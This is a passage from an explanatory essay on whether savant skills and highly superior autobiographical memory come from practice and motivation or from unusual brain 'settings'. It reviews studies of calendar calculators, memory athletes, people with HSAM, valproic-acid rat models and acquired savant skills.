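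The first experiment used online questionnaires to compare 44 autistic adults who said they had a savant skill, 36 autistic adults who did not, and 31 controls with neither autism nor a savant skill. The two autistic groups did not differ in social or communication skills. The results were at least three times as likely under the hypothesis of no difference as under the alternative, so the finding doesn't simply reflect a lack of data. The savants scored higher on one of four obsessional scales, the one covering worrying and taking a long time to get things "just right". People with HSAM also tend to have obsessional traits. The savants also reported greater sensitivity to sights, sounds and other sensations, a stronger drive to find rules in systems, and more technical and spatial interests.

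These results favour the obsessive version of the motivation explanation, but not strongly. Seven savants scored above a threshold that suggests obsessive-compulsive disorder, against two of the other autistic people and one control, and that difference could be due to chance. Nobody tested the savants' skills. They counted as savants because they answered yes when asked whether they had abilities beyond those of the general population. Someone who says yes to that may also be more likely to agree with statements such as "I am fascinated by numbers", which was on the technical and spatial scale. The autistic participants were also adults able to take part independently, so the results may not apply to people like DG.

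In the second experiment, Hughes and colleagues taught calendar calculation to 13 autistic savants, 10 autistic people without a savant skill and 35 controls. None of the savants had listed calendar calculation among their skills, and the three groups were equally good at adding two-digit numbers. Everyone spent around 35 minutes working through three online tutorials about the year 2015. The first explained which months have matching weekdays, so someone who knows the weekday of 8 January also knows the weekday of 8 October. The second explained how to step from one month to another, and the third explained that the 1st, 8th, 15th, 22nd and 29th of a month share a weekday.

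The final test had 40 questions. Half were easier because each date fell in a matching month and on the same weekday as the date before it.

| Group | People | Average correct out of 20 (both question types) | Average time on the harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic savants | 13 | 14.7 | 17.8 seconds |
| Other autistic people | 10 | 11.6 | 12.1 seconds |
| Controls | 35 | 15.4 | 12.1 seconds |

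The savants were no more accurate than the controls, and they were about six seconds slower on the harder questions. All three groups enjoyed the task about equally and reported similar strategies. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the savants were checking their answers more carefully, which would fit their scores on the "just right" scale. Their equal performance on the arithmetic test makes it less likely that they were slower because they found the task harder.

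After half an hour of practice, the controls got about three-quarters of the answers right, compared with the one in seven expected from guessing. So the basic skill is easy to learn, at least for a single year. The figure is slightly inflated, because Hughes and colleagues excluded six people who scored below chance. The controls took twelve seconds a date, much slower than DG's 4.6 seconds or YV's two-thirds of a second, but they had practised very little.

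The experiment also counts against the version of the settings explanation in which savants have a high learning rate for all kinds of material. If that were true, they should have got more out of the same tutorials. They didn't, although with 13 savants the study could easily have missed an advantage of two or three questions in 20. It also tested how well people follow explicit rules. A savant with an unusual memory might do no better at that but remember far more of a page of dates a month later, which the study didn't test.

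### Memory training

A student known as SF is the best evidence of how far practice can take an ordinary memory. Ericsson, Chase and Faloon described his training in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980). An experimenter read him random digits at one per second, and he tried to repeat them in order. The next list was one digit longer if he succeeded and one digit shorter if he failed. He could repeat about seven digits at first, like most people, and about 79 after some 230 hours of practice over 20 months.

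SF was a keen runner, and he learned to turn groups of three or four digits into running times. For example, he remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He turned digits that could not be a time into an age or a date. He then organised the groups into larger groups, so that he always knew where he was in the list. Before he had developed other codes, the researchers gave him sequences that could not be running times, and his performance fell almost to where it had started. After three months of training, they switched from digits to letters, and he could remember only about six letters.

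If training had raised SF's learning rate or slowed his forgetting, his memory for letters should have improved too. These settings apparently stayed the same while his performance on one task rose more than tenfold. Similarly, Chao Lu, who recited 67,890 digits of pi in 2005, had a normal digit span when Hu, Ericsson and colleagues tested him. Someone who saw only the performances could easily have concluded that both men had extraordinary brains.

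Researchers can make the same mistake with savants. Daniel Tammet, an autistic man who has recited more than 22,000 digits of pi, describes numbers as shapes and landscapes. *Dazzled by the Mystery of Mentalism* discusses a performance in which he divided 13 by 97 in his head. The decimal expansion of any fraction with 97 as its denominator repeats the same 96 digits from a different starting point, so one memorised string gives the answer to all such divisions. Ronald Doerfler, a skilled mental calculator, expected someone reciting from memory to pause between memorised chunks, and he found such pauses when he timed Tammet's recitation. Tammet may still experience numbers as landscapes, but he could have done this division without them.

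Memory athletes show that these techniques work for many people. Dresler and colleagues studied 23 of the world's top 50 in *Mnemonic Training Reshapes Brain Networks to Support Superior Memory* (2017). Twenty minutes after studying a list of 72 words, the athletes remembered about 71 on average, while people of similar age and intelligence remembered about 40. The athletes' brains had no striking anatomical differences, but the regions worked together in a slightly different pattern.

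Dresler and colleagues then trained 51 people with no experience of memory techniques. One group spent 40 half-hour sessions over six weeks learning the memory palace technique. A second group spent as long on a demanding short-term memory exercise, and a third did no training. At the start, the groups remembered between 26 and 30 of the 72 words on average. Afterwards, the memory palace group remembered 35 more words, the second group 11 more and the third seven more. Four months later, with no further training, the memory palace group still remembered 22 more words than at the start.

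Those 20 hours took ordinary people most of the way to an athlete's score on this test. But the test was easy for the athletes, because many of them could have learned a much longer list. The training also moved the novices' brain activity towards the athletes' pattern, which suggests that the athletes' unusual patterns may be partly due to practice. Likewise, differences between savants' brain scans and other people's could come from years spent on one subject.

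### Does matching a savant explain the savant?

An ordinary person could match a savant's answers while using a quite different method. JC beat most of the savants at naming weekdays, but he struggled when Cowan and O'Connor asked him for years in which, for example, 1 March fell on a Wednesday. The abler savants listed several such years in order. A method like Conway's turns a date into a weekday, so using it to find years that fit a given date and weekday means trying one year after another. Someone who has memorised which years share a calendar can recall them directly.

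This shows that a trained expert's success is only weak evidence about how a savant works. It doesn't show that the savants have unusual settings, since JC could presumably have memorised the list too. DG and RN differed, and FB used two methods, so there may be no single explanation even for this one skill.

The evidence from memory training has a similar weakness. SF and the memory athletes had to know that a test was coming and do something deliberate with each item. Kim Peek reportedly read a page in eight to ten seconds. For a 300-word page, that is at least 30 words a second, which leaves no time to place an image for each word along an imaginary route. If Peek remembered such pages word for word, which remains unproven, memory techniques don't explain his memory.

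To choose between the explanations, researchers need to know how much savants practise, and the evidence on this is poor. Many reports describe an interest in calendars, but they don't give the hours spent studying them. FB's family said he studied calendars, and Budge describes two boys aged five and six who were deliberately learning them. The boys could cover fewer than ten years and took more than ten seconds to answer, well below the adult savants' level, as one would expect if practice matters. Relatives may not know how much a savant practises. *Veridical mapping in savant abilities, absolute pitch, and synesthesia* describes FC, whose parents had noticed his interest in calendars from the age of six but did not know he could calculate weekdays until researchers tested him.

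Even a young calendar calculator could have practised for many hours. DG was nine when Kennedy and Squire first tested him. A child who spends an hour a day on calendars from the age of six will have done nearly 1,100 hours by that age, almost five times as many as SF needed to reach 79 digits.

Cowan still doubts that practice is enough. The skill often appears suddenly between the ages of five and eight, apparently without teaching, and the two boys were also exceptionally good at arithmetic. He told Budge that the only way to settle the question would be to give a group of children calendars and minimal instruction and follow their development, but he did not expect any parents to volunteer. A less drastic study would record how long young savants spend on their subject and compare their progress per hour with that of other people learning the same material. Without such a record, a supporter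 of the motivation explanation can say that anyone who failed to match a savant didn't practise enough.

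## Why do some people remember almost every day of their lives?

Highly superior autobiographical memory (HSAM) looks like better evidence of unusual settings than calendar calculation does, because a calendar savant may have spent thousands of hours on calendars, while few people deliberately memorise what they ate on an ordinary day. People with HSAM say that they use no memory techniques and that they recall the days without effort.

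### AJ and the screening tests

The first modern case was a woman who wrote to researchers in California at the age of 34, describing a memory that was "non-stop, uncontrollable and totally exhausting". Elizabeth Parker, Larry Cahill and James McGaugh published a study of her in 2006, calling her AJ. Given a date, she could name the weekday and say what she had done. She had also kept a detailed diary for most days between the ages of 10 and 34, so a sceptic could suspect that she remembered her life because she had studied it. Researchers have since found almost a hundred more people with this kind of memory, according to *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*, a systematic review of 20 studies by Talbot, Convertino and colleagues (2024).

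Most of these studies use two screening quizzes, which LePort, Mattfeld and colleagues (2012) describe in *Behavioral and neuroanatomical investigation of Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*. The first has 30 questions about public events in the person's lifetime. Half name an event, such as Jimmy Carter winning the Nobel Peace Prize, and ask for the date. The other half give a date and ask what happened. Every question also asks for the weekday. Anyone who gets at least half of the 88 points goes on to the second quiz, in which a computer picks ten random dates since the person turned 15. For each one, the person must give the weekday, a public event from within a month of the date, and something they did that day. The pass mark is 65%.

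Of 115 people who said they had HSAM, 41 did well enough on the first quiz to continue. Thirty-six of them took the second quiz and 31 passed. Eleven, including AJ, then came to the laboratory. On the ten random dates, these eleven had given the right weekday 97% of the time, a public event 87% of the time and a personal event 71% of the time. The controls scored 15% on weekdays (about what guessing would produce), 1.5% on public events and 8.5% on personal events.

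The second quiz gives a point for any personal memory, true or false, so LePort and colleagues also asked about five events, such as the first day of university, and checked the answers against transcripts, photographs, diaries and weather records. People in the HSAM group gave an average of 34 checkable details. Ten of the eleven made no mistakes, and the other got one detail out of 33 wrong. Controls gave only 11, even though the researchers assumed that all of their details were correct.

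The claimants' scores on the first quiz fell into two clusters, one overlapping with the controls and one far above them, which LePort and colleagues took as a sign of two separate populations. The same pattern in the general public would count against the genetic-tail explanation, which places people with HSAM at the end of a smooth curve. But the claimants had all chosen to contact the laboratory. People with a fairly good memory for their past had little reason to do so, and their absence could have created the gap between the clusters.

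### Do they record more or forget less?

A person could have such a memory for three reasons. They might encode each day more strongly, as they would with a high learning rate, and so keep a richer record of it. They might record an ordinary amount but forget it more slowly, either because their memories decay slowly or because they keep going over them. Or they might store no more than anyone else but be better at retrieving it. A photograph can bring back a day that someone thought they had forgotten, so at least some of what people seem to have forgotten must still be stored.

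LePort, Stark and colleagues (2016) tried to distinguish between the first two possibilities in *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory*. They telephoned 27 people with HSAM and 20 controls and asked what had happened on each day of the past week, and on the same seven dates one year and ten years before. A month later they called again without warning and asked about the original week. Scorers counted every detail specific to the day. For example, "I took my brother to the dentist in the morning" has three: the brother, the dentist and the morning.

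| Time since the day | Average lead of the HSAM group (details per day) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.5 | −5.4 to 8.4 |
| 1 month | 17.7 | 10.8 to 24.5 |
| 1 year | 17.0 | 10.1 to 23.9 |
| 10 years | 13.8 | 6.9 to 20.7 |

The two groups recalled about the same amount from the past week, but after a month the HSAM group recalled far more. People with HSAM do forget. Their recall fell by about 15 details per day between the first call and the second. Judging by the figures, the controls lost about 31, or twice as many. Half of the controls then recalled too little to show what kind of details they had kept. The other half mostly remembered the gist, while the HSAM group still remembered many of the minor details.

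LePort and colleagues concluded that people with HSAM learn normally but retain far more. The evidence that they learn normally is weaker than it looks. Each person had only two minutes to describe each day, and for the most recent week almost everyone in both the HSAM and comparison groups had more to say when time ran out. The limit could therefore have hidden an advantage in the HSAM group. The researchers retested five people from each group without a limit, on the previous day and on a day six days earlier, and again found no significant difference, but a test that small could have detected only a very large one.

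They also could not check most of the details. The HSAM group's accounts were very consistent from one call to the next, which makes outright invention unlikely, but a person can repeat the same mistake. Talbot and colleagues suggest giving people wearable cameras, so that researchers would know what happened on the days they ask about.

### How do they find the right day?

There is good evidence that people with HSAM are better at retrieval. Talbot and colleagues summarise the first group study of brain activity during recall, which Valerio Santangelo and colleagues published in 2018. Eight people with HSAM and 21 controls recalled events, such as the last time they took a train, while in a scanner. The HSAM group reached their memories faster and described them in more detail afterwards. They were no faster at general knowledge tasks, such as listing vegetables.

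Retrieval activated more than twice as many brain regions in the HSAM group as in the controls, including parts of the prefrontal cortex and the area where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. These regions mostly belong to the network that everyone uses for personal memories. The extra activity doesn't necessarily produce the better memory, since a person who remembers more has more to think about. Talbot and colleagues propose scanning both groups while they recall very recent days, which they should remember in similar amounts of detail.

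The most detailed study of retrieval concerns BB, a 20-year-old student. In *Brain activation in Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory*, Mazzoni, Clark and colleagues (2020) gave him about 500 random dates, and he had a memory for 88% of them. When they checked facts such as the weather or a television programme, he was right 98% of the time. He took an average of 1.8 seconds to retrieve a memory. Controls rarely retrieved one, and took 11.5 seconds when they did.

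To test BB in the scanner, Mazzoni and colleagues chose 50 dates for which he had reported a memory three months earlier and 50 for which he had reported none. In the scanner, he remembered 43 of the first set and 15 of the second. When questioned again later, he described those 15 days almost as consistently as the other days he had remembered. If the memories were genuine, they were already in his brain when he first failed to recall them. The same could be true of many days that other people think they have forgotten.

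When a memory first came to BB, areas involved in vision were active, but his hippocampus, which is normally important for personal memories, was not detectably active. Mazzoni and colleagues suggest that he may retrieve a day much as other people retrieve the fact that two times two is four, and only then fill in the experience. This is a guess based on one man's scans, and Santangelo's group did find activity in the hippocampus when they used events as cues.

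The kind of cue may matter a great deal. Mazzoni and colleagues tested five more people with HSAM, who beat controls when the cue was an event but excelled only when it was a date. RS, an Australian woman with HSAM, gave no more detail than controls when she could choose which event to describe from a period of her life. All eleven people in the 2012 study knew that the calendar repeats every 28 years, although they said they hardly ever studied calendars. Someone who files each day under its date can go straight to the memory when asked about 9 May 2011, while most people have no way to begin the search.

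The controls might therefore have retained more than they could retrieve in the forgetting tests. Anyone can work out which day was last Thursday, but a bare date from a month or a year ago means little to most people. However, the HSAM group also did better with event cues, so a good index of dates is unlikely to fully explain their advantage.

Another idea about retrieval is that a person with so many memories might need to be unusually good at suppressing irrelevant ones, both to find the right day and to avoid constantly recalling others. Talbot, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring Inhibitory Control Processes in Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*. They gave six tests of suppression to DT, a 33-year-old Italian journalist with HSAM, and to 20 men of similar age and education. In one test, participants had to complete a sentence with a word that made no sense.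 DT was not reliably better or faster than the controls on any of the six.

Some of the tests were too easy to reveal a superior ability, and only one of the six involved memory. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that DT has exceptional mental control. Talbot and colleagues offer "cue overload" as another possible explanation for why his memories don't overwhelm him. The more memories a cue is linked to, the less likely it is to bring any one of them to mind, so having a great many memories could itself keep them from intruding.

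### How narrow is the advantage?

If a high learning rate or slow memory decay were responsible for highly superior autobiographical memory (HSAM), the advantage should extend to material unrelated to the person's life. In LePort and colleagues' 2012 tests, the HSAM group did not significantly outperform controls at repeating digits, redrawing an abstract design or remembering pairs of words. The group did do better at matching names to faces (9.7 out of 28, against 4.8 for controls), recalling a short story and remembering a display of 15 objects.

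LePort and colleagues point out that names and stories resemble the material of everyday life. This explanation fits the display of unrelated objects less well. No more than eleven people took each test, so some real differences could also have gone unnoticed.

A more serious problem with using these tests to judge how quickly people forget is that they measured recall within moments of learning. Someone whose memories decayed at half the usual rate could get an ordinary score on a test that ends after a minute. But in the 2016 study, the two groups did not differ clearly even after several days.

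Another experiment by LePort's group, described in a review by Talbot and colleagues, avoids this problem. An experimenter chatted with each participant, asking questions such as "How was your weekend?" and telling stories, including one about seeing a gun on campus. One week and one month later, the researchers asked participants what they and the experimenter had said. The HSAM group were much better than controls at remembering their own answers, but no better at remembering the experimenter's stories.

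This is the strongest evidence that the advantage is narrow, because both kinds of material came from the same conversation and participants remembered them over the same period. It also strengthens the case that people with HSAM retain more about themselves, since nobody had to find the conversation by its date. Other delayed tests also suggest that the advantage is narrow. Three weeks and six months after an election, people with HSAM were no better than controls at remembering how they had felt about it. Some people with HSAM could not say what an interviewer had been wearing, even after sitting opposite them for hours.

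Santangelo, Pedale and colleagues (2025) looked for a more general difference in *Altered brain activity during active forgetting in highly superior autobiographical memory*. They showed 12 people with HSAM and 30 controls one word at a time, each followed by an instruction to remember or forget it. Five minutes later, participants recognised 75% of the words they had been told to remember and 64% of those they had been told to forget. The two groups did not differ, and the statistical evidence favoured no difference by about four to one.

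The HSAM group did show more activity in frontal and parietal regions as soon as a word appeared, before they knew whether they would need to remember it, and more in regions along the brain's midline when they successfully forgot one. Santangelo and colleagues think that people with HSAM process everything more thoroughly, whether or not it matters, and then have to work harder to forget. But the extra processing did not give them better memory for the words, and processing everything more thoroughly should also have helped them remember the experimenter's stories.

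People with HSAM are also as easy to mislead as anyone else. Patihis, Frenda and colleagues (2013) tested this in *False memories in highly superior autobiographical memory individuals*. After seeing a list of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "dream", the HSAM group falsely remembered a related word that wasn't on the list, such as "sleep", about as often as controls did. They were just as likely to say they had seen nonexistent footage of a plane crash. When the researchers gave them false information about a series of photographs, the HSAM group had more false memories overall than controls.

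People with HSAM seem to rebuild their memories as everyone does, but from better-preserved pieces, so HSAM isn't a recording of the past. The test materials had little to do with the participants' own lives, though, and the participants might be harder to mislead about what they did last summer.

### Is it all rehearsal?

According to the motivation explanation, people with HSAM may remember their past because they think about it so much. AJ spent excessive time recalling hers, according to the Center for the Neurobiology of Learning and Memory's *Scientific Reports on Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory*. Nine of the eleven people in the 2012 study said they habitually went over their memories. One thought each night about what had happened on that date in earlier years. Another passed the time in traffic jams by recalling as many days as possible from a particular year. They weren't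 trying to improve their memories, but retrieving something at intervals is a very effective way to remember it.

Rehearsing every day of one's life might be feasible, although Talbot and colleagues object that it would take far too long. Someone with 20 years of memories who each night reviewed that date in every past year would have 20 days to go through. At 15 seconds each, this would take five minutes a night, and they would revisit every day once a year.

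The HSAM group's lead before the first anniversary is harder to explain. The group was already far ahead after one month, so rehearsal could account for the lead only if its members also went over recent days within the first few weeks. LePort and colleagues asked people about their habits but didn't count how often each person went over a given day.

Much of the evidence for rehearsal comes from questionnaires about obsessional traits, such as hoarding, checking and a need for order. In LePort and colleagues' 2016 study, 32 people with HSAM scored 31.75 on average, close to the 33.3 of a group of patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and far above the 10 of healthy people tested alongside those patients. But both comparison figures date from 1970 and come from interviews, whereas the HSAM group filled in an online survey. The 2016 study's own controls averaged 23, less than one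 standard deviation below the HSAM group. That difference is real but much smaller than the 1970 figures suggest.

Among the 19 people with HSAM who had data on both measures, those with higher obsessional scores gave more consistent accounts when they described the same days twice, a month apart. The scores accounted for 30% of the variation in consistency. Obsessional people may rehearse more and so remember better. Or people whose past keeps coming back in detail may develop a habit of putting it in order. Meticulous people may also describe a day in the same thorough way each time, whether or not they remember it better. In Santangelo's 2018 study, people with HSAM had high obsessional scores as a group, but those with higher scores did not retrieve memories faster or in more detail.

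Obsessional traits are not necessary for HSAM, since some people with HSAM don't have them. BB showed no sign of OCD. Neither did GC, an Italian man who passed the HSAM screening at 75 and again at 80. DT scored 10 on a scale where 21 suggests OCD, while his controls averaged 16.

Mazzoni and colleagues go further and conclude from BB's case that compulsive rehearsal isn't essential either. That may be right, but a person can enjoy thinking about the past every day without symptoms of OCD. Ruling out rehearsal would require measuring how often BB thinks about his past.

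The eleven people in the 2012 study first noticed their ability at about ten and a half on average, and BB's memories of nearly every day begin at about 11. A child could take up a new habit at that age, but the brain is also still developing, so the age at which HSAM appears doesn't settle whether it comes from habit or from brain development.

Brain scans have not helped much to explain HSAM. LePort and colleagues found nine regions that differed in structure between the HSAM group and controls, including a bundle of fibres linking the temporal and frontal lobes and areas associated with habits and OCD. However, all the scanned controls were right-handed and five of the eleven people with HSAM were not, which could have produced some of the differences. Later studies have given inconsistent results, and scans of RS and GC found nothing unusual. Even a reliable difference might be a result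 of years of reminiscing rather than the cause of HSAM.

A more useful test would be whether ordinary people can acquire HSAM. Volunteers could learn the calendar, spend five minutes each night going over recent days and anniversaries, and take the random-dates quiz after a year or two. None of the 20 studies in Talbot and colleagues' review tried this. The motivation explanation would be much stronger if the volunteers came close to the pass mark, and weaker if they still couldn't remember an ordinary day.

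### What kind of setting could do this?

A general change in learning rate or memory decay doesn't fit the evidence, because it should have made the experimenter's stories as memorable as the participant's own. A more specific change might fit, because the brain already keeps some events longer than others. For example, stress hormones, acting through a region called the amygdala, strengthen memories of emotional events, which helps explain why people remember a car crash better than an uneventful drive.

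Talbot and colleagues suggest that this system may work unusually in people with HSAM. If it responded to every personal event as if it were important, they might remember an ordinary Tuesday for as long as they remember a wedding. But when LePort's group told participants an upsetting story, those with HSAM remembered no more of it than controls did. The system would therefore have to respond to whether an event is personal rather than to how emotional it is. Talbot and colleagues knew of no research on hormones or genes in HSAM, so this remains speculation.

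An engineer could build something similar by making a program's records of its own experiences fade more slowly than the rest of what it learns. The program would remember its experiences very well, but HSAM gives little reason to expect it to be better at anything else. People with HSAM generally have ordinary intelligence, and a 2022 study of 14 of them found no advantage in creative thinking.

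We can learn more from HSAM about how much a brain can hold. For dates ten years in the past, the HSAM group recalled about 14 more details per day than controls did. Over 30 years, that would come to more than 150,000 extra details, stored in a brain of ordinary size alongside everything else an adult knows. If most of those details are accurate, lack of room is probably not why other people forget their ordinary days.

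## Do savants' brains learn with different settings?

People with HSAM have exceptional memory mainly for their own lives. Savants excel at music, drawing and calendar calculation, so if unusual settings explain their skills, the same settings might help with other kinds of learning. Researchers have proposed several ways a savant's brain could differ. The psychiatrist Laurent Mottron focuses on perception, while the neuroscientists Henry and Kamila Markram focus on the connections between neighbouring neurons. Allan Snyder, of the University of Sydney, thinks savants can consciously access information that every brain contains but normally suppresses.

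### Sharper perception

Mottron's "enhanced perceptual functioning" model holds that autistic people perceive detail better than others, and that perception plays a larger part in their thinking and works more independently of the rest of the mind. *In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language* (Mottron, Ostrolenk and Gagnon, 2021) summarises the evidence. As a group, autistic people outperform others by 30% at telling similar visual patterns apart. On some tasks, autistic children find up to twice as many target letters as typical children. About 11% of autistic people have absolute pitch, compared with the usual estimate of one in 10,000 for Western populations. That would make it around a thousand times as common in autistic people, although the two figures come from different studies.

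None of this requires an unusual learning setting. A child with sharper hearing gets cleaner information from the same radio broadcast, and an ordinary learning algorithm learns faster from cleaner information. Perceptual strengths are also far more common than savant abilities. In one of the studies that Mottron and colleagues cite, 58% of autistic people had a peak of perceptual ability.

Mottron's theory of how perception turns into skill, called "veridical mapping", has two parts. First, young autistic children seek out material full of repeated patterns, such as letters, numbers and musical scales, and pick up its rules without instruction. Second, their brains tend to link two systems that share a structure. The notes of a scale come in a fixed order that repeats every octave, and so do their names. A child who permanently links each note to its name has absolute pitch. Similar links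 between written and spoken words would produce hyperlexia, the very early ability to read aloud. With enough links, the child can supply whatever is missing, such as the name of a note or the weekday of a date.

Such links work in both directions. This could explain why the better calendar savants could list years in which 1 March fell on a Wednesday, a task that JC, the mathematics professor, found hard. But a savant who had memorised a table of years could also use it in both directions. The theory also fits NP, who learned conventional music easily but struggled with whole-tone music. According to Kaufman in Scientific American, NP could also memorise conventionally ordered sentences despite his poor memory for digits, but most people find a sentence easier to remember than a string of digits.

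The first part of veridical mapping is close to the motivation explanation, because it concerns what children attend to. Only the second part involves a difference in how the brain changes, and Mottron and colleagues say only that greater plasticity (readiness of connections to change) possibly helps. A later version is further from the settings explanation. *New theoretical advances in the understanding of autistic "special abilities"* (Mottron, Desrosiers and colleagues, 2024) proposes that special abilities arise when the brain's language system works on language-like material unrelated to communication. On this view, a calendar savant may be using the same ability that every toddler uses to work out grammar from examples, but on a different kind of data.

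There is little evidence for the mechanism itself. Veridical mapping predicts the combination found in FC, the calendar calculator whose parents did not know he could name weekdays. He has savant skills, absolute pitch and associations resembling synaesthesia. But he is only one person, and Bouvet et al. acknowledge in *Veridical mapping* that there is too little evidence on how enhanced perception leads to savant abilities.

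### Intense World theory

Henry Markram, Tania Rinaldi and Kamila Markram proposed a more physical theory in *The Intense World Syndrome* (2007). In their theory, small circuits in the autistic brain react too strongly to sights and sounds, and the connections within them strengthen too much when active. The rest of the brain has trouble controlling these circuits, so the person's attention sticks to fragments of a scene. These fragments leave very strong memories, which draw the person's attention back to them. The person becomes extremely good at a few things, but finds much of the world painfully intense and retreats into routines.

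If this is right, unusual settings partly cause savants' obsessive practice. Evidence that savants practise a great deal would then not favour the motivation explanation, because the settings explanation predicts it too.

Most of the direct evidence comes from rats. For *Hyperconnectivity of Local Neocortical Microcircuitry Induced by Prenatal Exposure to Valproic Acid*, Rinaldi, Silberberg and Markram gave pregnant rats a single injection of valproic acid and studied slices of their pups' brains about two weeks after birth. They recorded from up to seven neurons at once in the area that processes touch, made them fire, and checked which of the others responded.

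| Measurement | Untreated rats | Exposed rats |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons within about 0.05 mm of each other with a direct connection | 10% of 458 pairs | 16% of 420 pairs |
| Neurons 0.1 to 0.2 mm apart with a direct connection | 5% of 86 pairs | 3% of 130 pairs (no significant difference) |
| Points of contact in each connection | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Maximum strength of a connection | 4.2 millivolts | 3.3 millivolts |

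The often-quoted figure of 50% more connections refers to the share of close neighbours that were connected, which rose from 10% to 16%, and not to the total amount of wiring. An average pair of neighbours had 0.10 × 5.0 = 0.50 points of contact in the untreated rats and 0.16 × 3.3 = 0.53 in the exposed ones. These totals are rough, because Rinaldi and colleagues counted contacts in only seven connections per group. But the neurons seem to have spread a similar number of contacts over more partners.

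Each neuron was also harder to excite, but the circuit as a whole reacted nearly twice as strongly to electrical stimulation. Rinaldi and colleagues speculate that the extra connections came first and that the weaker connections and less excitable neurons were the brain's attempt to compensate.

Another experiment by the same group comes closer to measuring a learning setting. The researchers repeatedly activated connected neurons together. In the exposed rats, this more than doubled the response across the connection, a larger gain than in untreated rats. The exposed rats also had more than twice the usual amount of two components of NMDA receptors, proteins that help connections strengthen.

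After the rats learned to fear a signal, their fear memories were still unusually strong up to three months later. The rats were also more afraid of similar signals, and slower to lose their fear once the signal no longer meant danger.

A high learning rate can't explain all of this. In the simple learning rule from the first section, a learner with a high rate picks up beliefs quickly and drops them quickly when the evidence changes, but these rats acquired a strong fear and kept it. They also generalised more than other rats, whereas the savants in question are known for their memory for detail. *The Intense World Syndrome* reports that the exposed rats were better at learning to blink in response to a signal, which is the nearest thing to a talent it reports in them.

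### Later evidence on Intense World

The changes extend beyond the part of the brain that handles touch. Rinaldi, Perrodin and Markram (2008) found that neighbouring neurons in the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and attention, had more connections, and that these connections strengthened more readily. In *Assessment of behavioral, morphological and electrophysiological changes* (2023), another group also found overactive prefrontal neurons. Exposure after birth had the opposite effect.

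More recent rat studies make the changes look more like damage than a useful setting. In *Individual and Sex Differences in Behavior and Cortical Excitability* (2026), exposed males had a more excitable prefrontal cortex, and the effect was stronger in animals with worse malformations and behavioural problems. Females showed a more complicated pattern. In *Prefrontal Cortex 5‐HT1A Receptor‐Coupled Inwardly Rectifying Potassium Channels Decreased Seizure Susceptibility* (2026), a convulsant drug caused seizures sooner in exposed rats than in other rats, and the seizures lasted longer.

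It is also unclear how much these rats have in common with autistic people. The Transmitter's *Intense world* points out that valproic acid causes only a fraction of autism cases. *The Intense World Syndrome* cites a study in which only five of 56 children exposed to valproic acid alone met the criteria for autism. The Markrams nevertheless say in Spectrum's *How to evaluate the intense world paradigm* that every child who is genuinely autistic experiences an intense world.

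That claim is hard to reconcile with what autistic people report and do. Remington and Frith observe that some react strongly to sound, light and touch, while others barely react to sounds or pain, or crave stimulation. They add that researchers disagree about whether more neural activity helps or hinders the brain. *Processing of expressions by individuals with autistic traits* (2021) found that people with many autistic traits had larger brain responses to repeated faces but were worse at recognising the expressions. The paper presents this as support for Intense World. If so, it supports the theory's claim about overload, but gives no reason to think that overreactive circuits make anyone more skilful.

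Human brain scans have not settled the matter either. *Abnormalities in the zinc-metalloprotease-BDNF axis may contribute to megalencephaly and cortical hyperconnectivity* reports that early studies found weaker connectivity in autism, that a critical analysis of 32 studies then concluded the results may depend on the method, and that later studies of children found stronger connectivity. These scans measure whether activity in different parts of the brain rises and falls together. They are also far too coarse to show whether two neurons a twentieth of a millimetre apart are connected.

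Fragile X syndrome is a genetic condition that often involves autism. *Of Men and Mice* reports that most studies of people with the syndrome fit the idea of overactive brain circuits, but two found reduced activity in some regions and another found normal inhibition.

Even if the Intense World theory were right about autism, it would not by itself explain savants, because most autistic people would have the overreactive, highly plastic circuits it describes but no savant skill.

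### Skills that appear after brain damage

Some people acquire a savant skill as adults. Kaufman describes work by Bruce Miller and colleagues on frontotemporal dementia, a disease that destroys tissue in the frontal and temporal lobes. As their dementia progressed, some patients with damage on the left side suddenly became interested in art or music and developed a talent for it. Their paintings were mostly realistic or surrealistic, with no symbolism, and the patients compulsively repeated the same designs. Some said they felt as though a need to create had taken over their brain.

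*Explaining and inducing savant skills* (Snyder, 2009) collects similar reports of people who developed skills in art, music, mathematics or calendar calculation after an injury, a stroke or a severe illness. In some cases, the skills faded as the person recovered.

Cases like these are hard to explain by practice alone. SF needed 230 hours of practice to reach a digit span of 79, and someone who never cared about drawing but draws brilliantly within days of an injury can't have practised for nearly that long. People also don't normally lose a skill they have practised for months when they recover from an illness.

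However, a patient whose skill appeared "suddenly" may have practiced a lot if they did little else. Seven hours of painting a day is 210 hours in a month, and most healthy adults don't know how well they would draw after that much practice. The best evidence would be dated drawings from before the illness and from the first few days after the change. Doctors are also more likely to write about a patient who starts to paint than about one with the same damage who doesn't, so published cases can't show how often damage produces a skill.

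Sudden onset is a problem for the settings explanation too. A patient whose learning rate had risen would still need time to learn, and would presumably keep what they had learned after recovering. A skill that comes and goes with an illness looks more like a change in access to something already in the brain. For example, a person who has listened to music for 60 years knows a great deal about melody and harmony, even if they have never played an instrument.

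Darold Treffert, the savant specialist, goes further, proposing that savants inherit some of this knowledge and don't need to learn it. Kaufman objects that genes code for proteins, which are very different from knowledge of music. He suggests that savants learn without noticing, as everyone does with language, and that their brain wiring makes this easier in certain fields.

Several of these ideas involve the right hemisphere compensating for weakness in the left. In the 1980s, Norman Geschwind and Albert Galaburda suggested how this could happen before birth. The left hemisphere usually finishes developing later, so testosterone in a male fetus has longer to slow its growth, and the right hemisphere may become dominant. This could explain why male savants outnumber female ones by about five to one. But about half of savants are autistic, and autism is also more common in males, so the ratio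 is weak evidence for this mechanism.

### Can magnetic pulses produce savant skills?

Snyder thinks everyone has latent savant skills. To recognise a dog, the brain has to work out its edges, shading and proportions, but once it has the label "dog", it keeps those details out of consciousness. In Snyder's view, savants lack this suppression and can consciously access the details.

Snyder tested the idea by trying to switch off the suppression. In transcranial magnetic stimulation, a coil held against the head sends magnetic pulses into the brain, and slow, repeated pulses temporarily reduce activity in the area beneath. He and other researchers aimed these pulses at the left anterior temporal lobe. This region is important for concepts and names, and it is one of the areas that degenerate in the patients who took up art.

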